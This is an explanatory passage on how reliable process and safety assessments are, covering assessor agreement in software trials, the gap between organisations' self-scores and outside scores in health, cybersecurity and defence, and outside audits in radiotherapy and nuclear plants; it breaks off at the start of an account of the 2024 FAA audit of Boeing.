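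Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997), in *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating*, examined how well assessors agreed on each practice in the capability scale rather than on each process. One such practice is recording data on how a process performs. Agreement was generally high, except on one practice. People who write a standard can use a result like this to find wording that needs work.

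The developers then revised the draft standard and cut the number of ratings for each process from 26 to 9. Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, tested the new version at Sanofi, a French drug company that uses software to support research and trials for new medicines. Both assessors were outsiders, so their ratings could not differ because one was an insider. They rated 40 process instances, up to level 3 of the scale.

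| What they rated | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the process achieves its purpose | 0.78 |
| Whether it keeps to time and resources | 0.64 |
| Whether documents and other products are under control | 0.60 |
| Whether it follows a standard process | 0.64 |
| Whether it has suitable people and infrastructure | 0.86 |
| Overall capability level | 0.70 |

All these values were significantly above the 0.4 threshold. They are weighted kappas, which give credit for near misses, whereas the aircraft study used unweighted kappas, so comparing the two does not show that two outsiders agree better than an outsider and an insider.

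The Sanofi result also depends on a single pair of assessors. One had worked in the software industry for 14 years and the other for 3. But they had carried out assessments together before, so each probably knew how strictly the other rated. A buyer who hires two firms whose assessors have never worked together shouldn't expect the same agreement. Simon and colleagues said that researchers would have to repeat the test with other pairs.

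Reducing the scale to fewer points did not help this time. For control of documents, weighted kappa fell from 0.60 to exactly 0 on a two-point scale, although the underlying ratings had not changed. Once the categories were merged, almost all the ratings fell into the same one, so they hardly varied. Someone who saw only the zero would think that the assessors had been guessing.

### What counts as a good kappa?

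By 1998 El Emam had enough data to replace the borrowed Landis and Koch table with one based on software assessments. He combined four studies, including the one at the aircraft manufacturer. Together they covered 75 process instances from 19 projects in seven European organisations.

He left out five of them. In four, both assessors had given every practice the same rating, so they agreed completely. But kappa can't be calculated when all the ratings fall in one cell of the table, because chance agreement is then 100 per cent and the denominator is zero. He dropped the fifth because one assessor in the aircraft study had shown extreme bias. That is reasonable for a table of typical results, but a company that commissions an assessment usually doesn't know which assessor is biased, so it can't drop him.

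For the remaining 70, the middle value of kappa was 0.62. A quarter were below 0.44 and a quarter above 0.78. These figures are easier to picture at the first bus depot, where chance agreement was 59 per cent:

| Kappa | Position among the 70 | Practices out of 40 on which the pair would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Bottom quarter ends here | About 9 |
| 0.62 | Middle | About 6 |
| 0.78 | Top quarter begins here | About 4 |

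A manager can look into all six disagreements, but a supplier could lose a contract if one of them is about the practice that decides the level. As El Emam pointed out, the benchmark only ranks an assessment against others from the trials. It does not establish which values are good enough for which decision, and if the average is too low, an above-average result may be too low as well.

El Emam also cited an earlier finding that assessors agree more closely on processes with higher capability. This suggests that ratings are least repeatable for weaker processes, where managers most need to rely on them.

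All the ratings in the benchmark came from individuals working alone. El Emam assumed that two-person teams would be more consistent than individuals, and three-person teams more consistent still. This is plausible, but he did not test it. In the first phase of the trials, 3 of 35 assessments had one assessor and 14 had two, so results for individuals were relevant to a good part of practice.

Medical researchers had long used kappa to check whether doctors agree on diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis and schizophrenia. Under a benchmark in medical textbooks, values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. These limits are close to those of El Emam's lowest and highest quarters, although he derived his from the data and the medical ones began as a rule of thumb. By the medical standard, agreement between a typical pair of software assessors would be "intermediate to good".

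The software figures come from pairs of assessors who heard the same answers in the same room, so a hospital can't use them to judge how far to trust its accreditation surveyors or to predict how closely they would agree on a ward. Surveying is more like software assessment than diagnosis is, since surveyors also compare practice with written standards. But a ward changes from hour to hour, and two surveyors who come on different days see different patients, staff and shortcuts.

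### What disagreement costs

When assessors disagree, they have to go back over their notes, reread documents or hold another interview. El Emam, Simon and colleagues (1998), in *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments*, measured this effort for the 40 process instances at Sanofi. The two assessors recorded the minutes they spent comparing evidence and agreeing on a joint rating.

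The effect of disagreement on assessors' time depended on the kind of process. For processes that span the whole organisation, such as providing skilled staff, assessors spent an average of about 70 person-minutes when their level of agreement was average. Each further disagreement among the five attributes they rated added about 25 person-minutes. For processes within a single project, they spent about 38 person-minutes, and the number of disagreements made no detectable difference. Only ten of the 40 instances were organisation-wide, so the 25-minute figure is rough.

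The assessors also spent somewhat more time collecting evidence on processes where they later disagreed. The researchers explained that assessors investigate further when they feel unsure of their judgement. If so, a long interview may indicate a hard case, and scheduling more time would not guarantee agreement.

Time pressure gives assessors a reason to agree too quickly. In a Software Engineering Institute survey cited by El Emam and colleagues, more than a third of team leaders were concerned about how long appraisals took, and respondents complained that they had too little time to reach consensus. Two tired assessors at the bus company could save half an hour by agreeing on "largely achieved" without rereading the roster. This is another reason to keep the ratings they wrote down before the discussion.

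### How solid is the software evidence?

The trials also produced a much higher reliability figure for internal consistency, which readers can easily mistake for agreement between assessors. In *The Internal Consistency of the ISO/IEC 15504 Software Process Capability Scale*, El Emam (1998) calculated how closely ratings of different attributes of the same process moved together, using 332 process instances from 30 assessments in Europe and Australia. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the result was 0.89 for levels 1 to 3 and 0.90 for levels 4 and 5.

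These values suggest that the attributes at each end of the scale measure something in common. They don't show whether a second assessor would have given the same ratings. An assessor who likes the depot manager and rates everything a step too high will produce consistent ratings, and so will one who forms an impression in the first hour and lets it influence the rest of the assessment.

Several studies had measured agreement between assessors, and most had found it moderate or better, by the time two critics, Gray and Smith, complained of "a lack of evidence to support the notions of repeatability and reproducibility" (quoted in El Emam and Goldenson, 1999, *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*). Their complaint was too strong, but it was fair about repeating whole assessments, which the studies did not test because their assessors shared interviews.

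The evidence was also narrow for such a widely used method. El Emam and Goldenson cite an estimate that organisations carried out about 1,250 assessments with the emerging standard between September 1996 and June 1998. The kappa benchmark came from seven organisations in a research trial. Their assessors knew their ratings would be compared, which may have made them more careful than usual. El Emam was an author of all these agreement studies except Park and Jung's, and he worked within the project developing the standard. The published tables include his failures and limits, which counts in his favour, but results from a group with no part in the project would have been more convincing.

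Most of the assessments behind these figures took place between 1995 and 1998, and the latest of the studies, Park and Jung's, dates from 2003. Assessors still use the four-point scale, but they now work from newer standards with different wording and more detailed rating guidelines. Those changes may have improved agreement between assessors. Finding out would take a new trial, preferably one in which two teams visit separately and choose their own questions.

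## Do organisations score themselves higher than outsiders score them?

Most self-assessments lack the safeguards of the software trials, and the people who fill them in are rating their own work. When a depot manager at the bus company scores his depot higher than an outside assessor does, the cause may be ordinary disagreement between two assessors or score inflation, a systematic tendency for self-ratings to be higher than the evidence supports.

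It takes many pairs of scores to tell whether organisations score themselves higher than outsiders do, because ordinary disagreements go in both directions and mostly cancel out in an average, whereas inflation does not. Ideally, each organisation would have a self-score and an outside score from about the same time and on the same scale, with neither rater knowing the other's score. Real comparisons usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions, which can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

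### Countries and their readiness for epidemics

The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to be able to detect, report and respond to health threats that could cross borders. For years, each government reported its own progress to the World Health Organization (WHO) in a questionnaire. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 in West Africa, several review panels concluded that the answers were not necessarily accurate. In 2016 WHO added Joint External Evaluations, which are visits by outside experts.

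Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, compared outside scores with self-scores from the same year for the 32 countries that had both. The outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower. The outside scale runs from 1 to 5, so the gap was at least a quarter of its range.

Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, found a gap of the same size when 74 countries had published evaluations. They converted the self-scores, which were percentages, to a five-point scale. Some of their averages, rounded to one decimal place, were:

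| Area | Self-score, 2016 | Self-score, 2017 | Outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases that spread from animals | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Surveillance | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Response to outbreaks | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Preparedness | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Trained staff | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The self-scores cover every country that reported (127 in 2016 and 163 in 2017), while the outside scores cover only the 74, so subtracting one column from the other gives only a rough estimate of the gap. Tsai and Turbat also ran paired tests, and trained staff was the only one of the 13 areas with no significant gap in either year. They suggested this is because every country has health professionals and a training programme, whether or not these are good enough.

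Countries help produce their own outside scores. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) explains that a country has to request the evaluation and first assess itself. Experts then visit for a week and work with the hosts to identify strengths and weaknesses. Because the experts start from the country's own view and officials can argue with them all week, the outside score is probably closer to the self-score than it would otherwise be. A fully independent team might have found a larger gap. Evaluation is also voluntary, and few high-income countries have requested it.

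However, the two sides used different instruments, which could produce a gap without anyone exaggerating. The old questionnaire had 256 questions and gave a percentage for each area, whereas the outside experts assigned levels. Suppose the bus company has 20 requirements for refitting wheels, four at each of five levels. A depot meets all of them except the second check, which belongs to level 2, and the four at level 5. It meets 15 of the 20, or 75 per cent, which converts to 3.75 out of 5. But if a depot must meet every requirement at one level before reaching the next, it stays at level 1. A manager using the percentage and an assessor using the levels would then report scores almost three points apart, even if both were honest and agreed on every fact.

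Tsai and Turbat's conversion has the opposite effect. It makes the self-scores too low, especially for the weakest countries, and so hides part of the gap. They divided the percentages by 20, which gives a scale that starts at 0, while the outside scale starts at 1. A country that reports 25 per cent therefore gets 1.25 instead of 2, the score a quarter of the way up a scale from 1 to 5.

### The gap after WHO changed its questionnaire

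In 2018 WHO replaced the old questionnaire with a shorter tool. It has 24 indicators, and for each one the country chooses the level, from 1 to 5, that describes it best. Each level comes with a list of things that the country must have in place. Three WHO officials, Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019), in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, compared the scores before and after the change:

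| | 2017, old questionnaire | 2018, new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-score | 75% | 53.2% |
| Average outside score | 56% | 52.6% |
| Average gap | 18 points | 0.5 points |
| Gap in individual areas | 9 to 30 points | −5 to 6 points |
| Correlation between the scores | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The gaps differ slightly from those calculated from the averages, presumably because of rounding. The gap closed because the self-scores fell by about 22 points, while the outside scores fell by only 3.

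The correlation between self-scores and outside scores matters as much as the average gap. If every country had inflated its score by exactly 18 points in 2017, WHO could have corrected the scores by subtracting 18 from each. But self-scores accounted for only about 35 per cent of the variation in outside scores that year (the square of the correlation). Two countries that both reported 75 per cent could have had very different outside scores, so no single correction would have worked for both. By 2018 the share had risen to about 76 per cent.

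Kandel and colleagues offer several explanations. The new tool is more specific and easier to interpret, and choosing one level is simpler than answering 256 questions. Countries had also learned from outside evaluations to bring ministries together and agree on a score, and the evaluations and other exercises gave them more information about themselves. The researchers did not try to separate these effects. They also set out to confirm an improvement in a tool that their own organisation had designed.

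The last explanation is hard to test because a government that has recently received an outside score can copy it into next year's self-assessment. Copying would produce a gap near zero and a high correlation even if governments had become no better at judging their own systems. The best test would be to compare the scores of countries that filled in the new tool before outsiders first visited them. Kandel and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the number of countries in each year. The countries evaluated in 2018 may also have differed from those evaluated in 2017, and WHO issued a second edition of the outside evaluation tool in 2018.

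The new wording can't be the whole explanation, because self-scores started to fall while countries were still using the old questionnaire. Tsai and Turbat found that scores in every area were significantly lower in 2017 than in 2016, with averages falling by between 2 and 8 points. Governments may have learned the standard from the first outside visits, or become more careful because they expected a visit. Tsai and Turbat also mention the possibility that funding had run short and some countries really were less prepared.

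Razavi and colleagues later compared the wording of the two tools' indicators, not the scores, so their paper is not further evidence that the gap has closed. Of the 24 self-assessment indicators, 13 matched the outside evaluation directly and 10 matched closely. In the close matches, the self-assessment tended to require less detail. For example, it has one indicator for communicating with the public in an emergency, while the outside evaluation has five. A country could honestly give itself a high mark on the single indicator and then lose points on some of the five.

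### The British government's computer systems

Until 2023, British government departments scored themselves each year against a minimum cybersecurity standard, with no independent check. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes the replacement scheme, GovAssure. Departments still assess their own critical systems, but against a more demanding framework, and an independent assessor then reviews the self-assessment and its evidence. In the first year, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them.

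Each of these 58 systems has both a self-score and an outside score against the same framework, a pairing that the American and many other schemes lack. The National Audit Office wrote that departments "largely overestimated" their resilience, particularly the less mature ones. It gave no figure, so "largely" could mean that most departments overestimated or that they did so by a wide margin.

In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), members of Parliament asked officials about the gap. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, said that officials had not expected the self-assessments and independent assessments to differ so much. Bella Powell, the government's cyber director, confirmed that they differed, but neither said by how much. Publishing the average difference would reveal little to an attacker about any particular system, and the government should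 have plenty of data by now. Powell said in March 2025 that departments had already submitted about 100 assessments in the second year, and a minister said in a written answer to Parliament in December that the third year had begun (Murray, 2025, *Cybersecurity*).

Officials estimated from the 2022 self-assessments that 25 per cent of government organisations met the minimum standard, and Powell said that the share reaching the required level under GovAssure was substantially lower. The difference doesn't measure how far organisations overrated themselves, because the new standard is also higher. A department could have scored itself accurately both times and still have passed in 2022 and failed in 2024.

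GovAssure's design probably makes the gap smaller than it would be between two independent scores. The reviewer's job is to check the accuracy of the self-assessment (Government Cyber Unit, *Stage 4*, a guide for reviewers), so the reviewer sees the department's score before reaching a conclusion. The department also selects and contracts the reviewer from among accredited suppliers (GovAssure, *Stage 4*, the scheme's guidance to departments), so the reviewer has a reason not to be too harsh. Officials were still surprised by the difference, so the overestimation was probably real.

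The 58 systems were not a random sample, however, so even a published average would not have represented the whole government. Departments chose which critical systems to assess, and the scheme left out "legacy" systems, which are outdated and often the most vulnerable. Independent review was compulsory for systems that belonged to lead departments or supported critical national infrastructure.

Powell also told the committee that organisations with higher independent scores were better at assessing themselves. Part of this may be arithmetic, because a high self-score is closer to a high independent score than to a low one. Suppose three bus depots all give themselves 80 per cent, and an outsider gives them 75, 60 and 40. The gaps are 5, 20 and 40 points, so the best depot's self-assessment appears the most accurate, even though all three managers gave the same score. To show that mature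 organisations have better judgement, officials would need to show that these organisations' self-scores also reflect the differences between their own stronger and weaker systems.

GovAssure collects both self-assessed and outside scores. In the Australian state of New South Wales, government agencies also rate their own cybersecurity, and a central unit has the power to audit the ratings. FST Media reported that the state's auditor found the unit had never done so, although earlier reviews had identified inaccuracies in the ratings.

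### American defence contractors

A US Department of Defense centre checks contractors against the 110 cybersecurity requirements described earlier. John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs the centre, said that only about 25 per cent of the roughly 300 contractors it had assessed met them all, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. About 20,000 companies had scores in the department's supplier database at the time, and Ellis said it worried him that many of those scores were very high.

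Contractors may inflate their scores, but these two facts don't prove it because the comparison is not paired. The 300 contractors are a small part of the 20,000, and Ellis did not say how the centre chose them. If it looked first at companies that handled the most sensitive work or seemed most likely to have problems, the remaining companies could be better or worse than those 300.

The two figures also measure different things. A contractor that misses three requirements worth 1 point each scores 107 out of 110 but is still among the 75 per cent that did not meet every requirement. Every contractor in the database could have scored itself accurately at 107, and the centre would still have found that none was fully compliant.

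A proper comparison would be easy to make. A full assessment by the department begins with the contractor's own score, so the centre should have both scores for many of the companies it visited. It could publish the average difference without naming any company.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, is one case in which both scores are public. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP admitted these facts in a 2025 settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

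The scoring rules show that at least 50 requirements MORSE counted as met in 2021 were unmet by the consultant's count. A score of 104 allows at most six unmet requirements, each worth 1 point. A score of −142 is 252 points below the maximum of 110, and losing that many points takes at least 56 unmet requirements, even if they include all the most heavily weighted ones. The two scores are 18 months apart, but a company is unlikely to lose 50 working security measures in that time.

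MORSE did not correct its official score until June 2023, almost a year after the consultant's warning and three months after the government subpoenaed it. The outside assessment found the weaknesses, but the consultant reported them to MORSE, so the finding was of little use to the department, which continued to see the uncorrected score of 104.

The MORSE case shows that a very large error can remain in an official database for more than two years, but it can't be used to estimate how much a typical contractor inflates its score. The case became public because a whistleblower sued under a law against false claims for government money, and few people would sue over a difference of five points.

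American auditors have found a similar problem in the ratings that government departments give their own computer projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, gave a red rating to more than a dozen projects that the defence department had marked green, for low risk, according to Nextgov's *Are CIOs being frank with the IT dashboard?* (2016). Neglect may explain some of the difference. The department had not updated the ratings for any of the 25 projects that the auditors examined, although the rules required monthly updates, so some ratings may have been accurate when managers entered them and become wrong later.

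### Why self-scores are too high

The most obvious cause is that a high score can win a contract, please a minister or keep a regulator away. Kelly Fletcher, a senior technology official in the US defence department, told Federal News Network that contractors that meet the requirements compete against others that don't. A contractor that honestly reports a low score may lose work to rivals that exaggerate, so even a company that would prefer to be honest has a reason to inflate its score.

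Tsai and Turbat tried to test whether governments inflate their scores on purpose. They expected a smaller gap in countries with strong civil liberties, where the press and the public can expose a false score. They split the countries into those with above-average and below-average gaps, then used a regression to see what distinguished the two groups. Civil liberties made no significant difference. The stronger predictor was the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Higher development multiplied the odds of an above-average gap by about 3.2, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 5.9.

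This is evidence, though not very strong, against the simple view that secretive governments lie and open ones tell the truth. Tsai and Turbat noticed that the gap tended to be large in both the freest and the least free countries, and a regression that tests for a steady trend can easily miss a U-shaped pattern like this. They also found countries with few civil liberties that had given themselves 100 per cent on more than 80 per cent of the items despite low development and few health workers, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for those scores.

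They attributed the large gap in developed countries to differences of interpretation, because such countries have many experts with their own views of the standard. But they did not ask any experts for their interpretations. Arithmetic may explain part of this result too. The outside score cannot go below 1, so a country that gives itself 2 can overrate itself by at most one point, while a country that gives itself 5 can overrate itself by up to four. If developed countries give themselves higher scores, they have more room for a gap. The conversion to a five-point scale also hides more of the gap in countries with low scores.

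Tsai and Turbat found a larger gap in more developed countries, whereas Powell found a smaller gap in more mature British organisations. Both patterns could appear in the same set of scores. Powell sorted organisations by their outside score, and a low outside score makes the gap larger by definition. Tsai and Turbat sorted countries by development, which they measured separately.

Sometimes insiders overrate themselves because they don't know the standard or the facts. A depot manager who thinks "second check" means the same mechanic looking twice will tick the box in good faith. The fall in countries' self-scores after the first outside visits fits this explanation, although fear of being found out would have had the same effect. Joanna Davinson, then the British government's interim chief digital officer, told the Public Accounts Committee that about 15 per cent of the organisations her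 team had spoken to could not say what legacy technology they had, which means they could not accurately rate its security.

A survey of American contractors suggests that knowing a standard can make organisations less confident in their self-scores. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CyberSheath, a consultancy that sells help with these requirements, surveyed 302 contractors in 2026. Of those that had submitted self-scores that year, 65 per cent were very or extremely confident that the scores were accurate, down from 89 per cent in 2025 and 94 per cent in 2024. Over the same period the average self-score rose from −12 to 51.

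CyberSheath, which has a commercial interest in contractors doubting themselves, called this a "confidence disconnect". Contractors may know that they raised their scores faster than they improved their security. They may also have discovered how much evidence the standard demands, or become nervous because the government was prosecuting companies for false scores. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and different companies may have answered each year. Still, it is risky to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, because almost all the contractors were confident in their 2024 scores, which may have been as doubtful as those of 2026.

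Vague wording also contributes to the gap, but it can't explain it alone. If a scale is merely unclear, some people should read it too generously and others too strictly, and the average should be about right. But in 2017, the average self-score under the Health Regulations was higher than the outside score in all 13 areas. Something else must have raised the self-scores, and the reward for scoring high is a good candidate. When a requirement could mean two things, a manager who benefits from a high score will tend to choose the meaning that is easier to satisfy, perhaps without noticing. Precise wording removes that choice, which would explain how a new questionnaire could reduce the gap so much even if governments' motives had not changed.

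People also grow used to defects. After six years without an accident, the night mechanic and his manager may no longer see the missing second check as a weakness. Selting called this "home blindness". The explanation is plausible, but none of the comparisons tests it, because they do not separate old weaknesses from new ones. If habit is an important cause, insiders should overrate long-standing practices more than recent ones, and newcomers should give lower scores than long-serving colleagues. A company with several years of self-assessments could check both predictions.

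Finally, the insider may be right, since an outsider who visits for a week will miss some good practices as well as some bad ones. One insider at the aircraft manufacturer gave this reason for his higher ratings. Inside knowledge can explain some individual differences, but it is a weak explanation for the general pattern. If missing evidence were the main reason for the gap, the gap should shrink once insiders can supply that evidence. In the country evaluations, the hosts had a whole week to do so, and the outside scores were still at least a point lower. GovAssure's reviewers also saw the departments' evidence.

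### When insiders are accurate or too harsh

Under WHO's new tool, the average self-score was within a point of the average outside score, though for diseases that spread from animals the self-score was 5 points lower. Conditions favoured accurate self-scoring, because the levels were specific, several ministries had to agree on the score, and many governments knew that outsiders had visited or might visit soon. The average gap was half a point, but some countries can still have scored themselves much too high and others much too low, because such errors offset each other in an average. The correlation of 0.87 between the two scores suggests, however, that there were fewer large errors than before.

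Self-scores can also be too low, as the chief designer's ratings of maintenance at the aircraft manufacturer may have been. Incentives can lower scores too. A depot manager who wants head office to pay for a second night mechanic has a reason to describe his staffing as poor, and governments that hope for foreign aid may have a similar reason. Tsai and Turbat found that the countries that lowered their scores in 2017 were mostly less developed. They thought this might reflect a need for assistance, although those countries may just have become more realistic.

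Judging a self-score requires knowing what the organisation stood to gain from it. When a high score brings a contract, a contractor that admits to a weakness is probably telling the truth, because the admission could lose it the contract. Such admissions are common. In CyberSheath's surveys, contractors' average self-score was below zero in both 2022 and 2024. A buyer can reasonably believe those contractors about the requirements they say they have missed, and use outside assessors to check the ones they say they have met.

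## What do outside assessors find that insiders missed?

An outside assessor can lower a score without finding anything new. Suppose the manager of the depot with the short-staffed night shift writes in his self-assessment that one mechanic works alone at night, but still rates his staffing "largely achieved". An outsider reads the same roster and rates it "partially achieved". The score has dropped, but the manager had already reported the weakness. An outsider can also find a new weakness and still give the same score. The manager might rate the depot's records at 70 per cent because some job cards are illegible, while the outsider rates them at 70 per cent because some signatures are false, which he had missed.

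The score gaps between insiders and outsiders suggest that outsiders judge more strictly, but outsiders can be stricter without noticing more. To find out who notices more, researchers have to match the two groups' lists of weaknesses item by item. This also takes judgement, because "poor record-keeping" on one list and "second signature does not match the roster" on the other could be one finding or two.

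### Estimating what both lists miss

Two matched lists allow a rough estimate of the detection rate, even when nobody knows how many weaknesses there are. Suppose the bus company's insiders list 15 weaknesses and an outside team lists 24, with 10 on both lists. Together they have found 29 different weaknesses.

The outsiders found 10 of the insiders' 15, or two-thirds. If they were equally good at finding the weaknesses that the insiders missed, their 24 findings are two-thirds of all the weaknesses, so there are 36 in total:

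total = outsiders' findings × insiders' findings / shared findings = 24 × 15 / 10 = 36

| | Weaknesses | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders found | 24 | 67% |
| Insiders found | 15 | 42% |
| At least one team found | 29 | 81% |
| Neither team found | 7 | 19% |

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

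With lists this short, the estimate depends heavily on how many findings the person matching them judges to be shared. If that number is 12, the estimated total falls to 30, with 3 weaknesses unseen. If it is 8, the total rises to 45, with 14 unseen.

The method also assumes that the teams worked independently, and they seldom do. Suppose there are 36 weaknesses, and the outsiders read the self-assessment before they start. They confirm all 15 of the insiders' findings and add the 14 others they would have found anyway. They have 29 findings, 15 of them shared, and the formula gives 29 × 15 / 15 = 29. The company would conclude that the outsiders had found everything, although 7 weaknesses remain.

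In nuclear reviews, as in assessments of defence contractors and of countries' readiness for epidemics, insiders assess first and outsiders follow. Under WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025), the owner of a new plant assesses itself during the preparations and can identify its own issues before the reviewers arrive. A company that wanted a fair estimate of what outsiders find and insiders miss would have to keep the insiders' list from the outsiders until they had finished their own.

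Even independent teams tend to find the same obvious faults. If a company has 40 weaknesses, and any team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the other 20, two teams will each find about 20, and about 16 of those will be shared. The formula then gives a total of roughly 25 instead of 40.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If 4 of the findings that only the outsiders reported are mistaken, the correct calculation is 20 × 15 / 10, which gives 30, not 36. The estimate will also be too high if the insiders wrote mostly about the night shift and the outsiders visited by day, because the overlap will then be misleadingly small.

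### Hospitals' checks against an outside measurement

In radiotherapy, researchers can compare a hospital's own check with an outside measurement of the same treatment plan. Intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) varies the strength of the beams to give a tumour a high dose and the tissue around it a low one. Before treatment, hospital staff typically run each patient's plan without the patient, measure the dose and compare it with the dose calculated by software.

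The outside test covers more steps. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core in Houston, which checks hospitals that want to take part in clinical trials, sends them a phantom, a model of a head and neck with dose meters inside. Staff scan it, plan a treatment and irradiate it as they would a patient, and the centre reads the meters. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* gives the results of 1,139 irradiations between 2001 and 2011, from a programme that covered 763 institutions. To pass, a hospital had to deliver a dose within 7 per cent of its plan and within 4 millimetres of the planned position. Hospitals passed in 82 per cent of the irradiations, but would have passed in only 69 per cent if the limit on dose had been 5 per cent.

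In *Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery*, Kry and colleagues (2014) compared the results of 855 phantom irradiations from 2003 to 2013 with the hospitals' own checks. The hospitals' checks had caught between 2 and 18 per cent of the plans that failed the outside test, depending on how the researchers interpreted the hospitals' results. Individual checking methods caught between 3 and 54 per cent. No pass mark was good at both catching bad plans and clearing good ones.

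Part of the explanation could be that the hospital's check starts from a finished plan, so it can't detect a mistake in scanning or positioning. But Kerns, Stingo and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Planning System Calculation Errors*, found errors in the hospital's own dose calculation in most phantom failures. A check that compares measured and calculated doses ought to catch at least the larger of these errors.

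A low failure rate in a hospital's own checks is therefore weak reassurance. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* (Pulliam, Followill and colleagues, 2014) found that 2.3 per cent of 13,003 plans had failed one institution's in-house checks. In the phantom programme, 18 per cent of irradiations failed, even though its 7 per cent limit on dose was looser than the institution's 3 per cent limit at a single point. The institution may have been better than most, and its plans also covered other parts of the body. But Pulliam and colleagues warned that a programme with no failures may be using an insensitive check.

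The phantom study is one-sided because Kry and colleagues treated the outside result as the truth. In the bus company example, this would be like checking how many of the outsiders' 24 findings the insiders also had, but not how many of the insiders' 15 the outsiders had. If a hospital rightly rejected a plan that then passed on the phantom, the study would count the rejection as a false alarm. Some phantom failures may also be mistakes in handling the phantom that would not have harmed a patient. The study came from the Houston centre itself, which has an interest in showing that hospitals need its test.

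A Japanese group that runs cancer trials has nevertheless acted on the result. It makes hospitals stop enrolling patients until its outside audit is complete. According to *A virtual audit system for intensity‐modulated radiation therapy credentialing*, the group discussed using hospitals' own checks to shorten the wait, but kept the audit because of the findings of Kry and colleagues.

Outside measurements still turn up failures, especially in difficult treatments. Edward, Glenn and colleagues, in *Dose calculation errors*, report failure rates of 22 per cent for the Houston centre's spine phantom and 15 per cent for its moving lung phantom between 2013 and 2019. *Comprehensive end‐to‐end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy* reports that Australian auditors visited 128 facilities in Australia and New Zealand, and that 60 of the 782 plans they measured (8 per cent) failed.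 Failure rates alone don't show how many of these faults the hospitals had already caught, so they are weaker evidence than the paired comparison.

All of this evidence concerns only one technical check, not a whole process. The hospitals in Kry and colleagues' study had a check in place and had carried it out, so an assessor reading their records could reasonably have rated the practice "fully achieved". The outsiders did better because they had a different measurement, so we can infer little about whether they would also have been better at reading records or interviewing staff.

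### Nuclear review missions

Reviews of nuclear plants cover whole processes, so they could show whether the radiotherapy result holds more widely. WANO's peer reviewers watch staff at work, interview them and compare what they see with the industry's standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, reviews US plants in a similar way. Both organisations keep their reports confidential, so outside researchers cannot compare them with the plants' own lists of weaknesses.

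The IAEA is more open about its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions, which began in 1983. A government requests a mission 18 to 24 months ahead, and the plant agrees the scope with the IAEA at a preparatory meeting. The plant also assesses itself against the agency's safety standards before the team arrives, as the IAEA's *How to OSART* (2023) explains. Senior experts from other plants, technical organisations and regulators then review the plant's programmes with its staff and check how well these work in practice, normally in eleven areas such as maintenance, training and emergency preparedness. A follow-up visit comes 12 to 18 months later.

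The team makes a recommendation when the plant falls short of an IAEA requirement, and a suggestion when the plant meets the requirements but could do better. IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018*, an unofficial summary, counts 106 recommendations and 142 suggestions from 15 missions to plants, or about 17 issues per plant. Only the recommendations, about 7 per plant, clearly correspond to process weaknesses.

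The summary does not separate issues that were new to the plant from those it already knew about, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it. Some findings indirectly suggest that the teams found new weaknesses. The teams reported that staff at 4 of the 15 plants were not identifying and reporting equipment defects, and that staff at 8 did not always identify and deal with industrial safety hazards. Both are weaknesses in how a plant finds its own problems, and the self-assessment before the mission had evidently not corrected them. But a manager may already have known that staff reported too few defects and said so in that self-assessment.

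The IAEA told World Nuclear News that, by the follow-up visit, plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95 per cent of issues (*IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*). Plants seem to take the findings seriously, but this high rate of correction does not show whether insiders had missed the problems. Plants might act because a finding is new to them, or because an international team has given them a reason to fix a problem they already knew about.

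The count may be easier to make in the United States, where the NRC's inspection guidance defines "licensee-identified" as a separate class. The licensee is the company that operates the plant, so a researcher could use this class to count the problems the company found before the inspectors did.

### The 2024 audit of Boeing's 737 factory

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Three days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, began a special audit of Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. About 35 FAA staff worked on it for six weeks. Boeing got about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one or two weeks.

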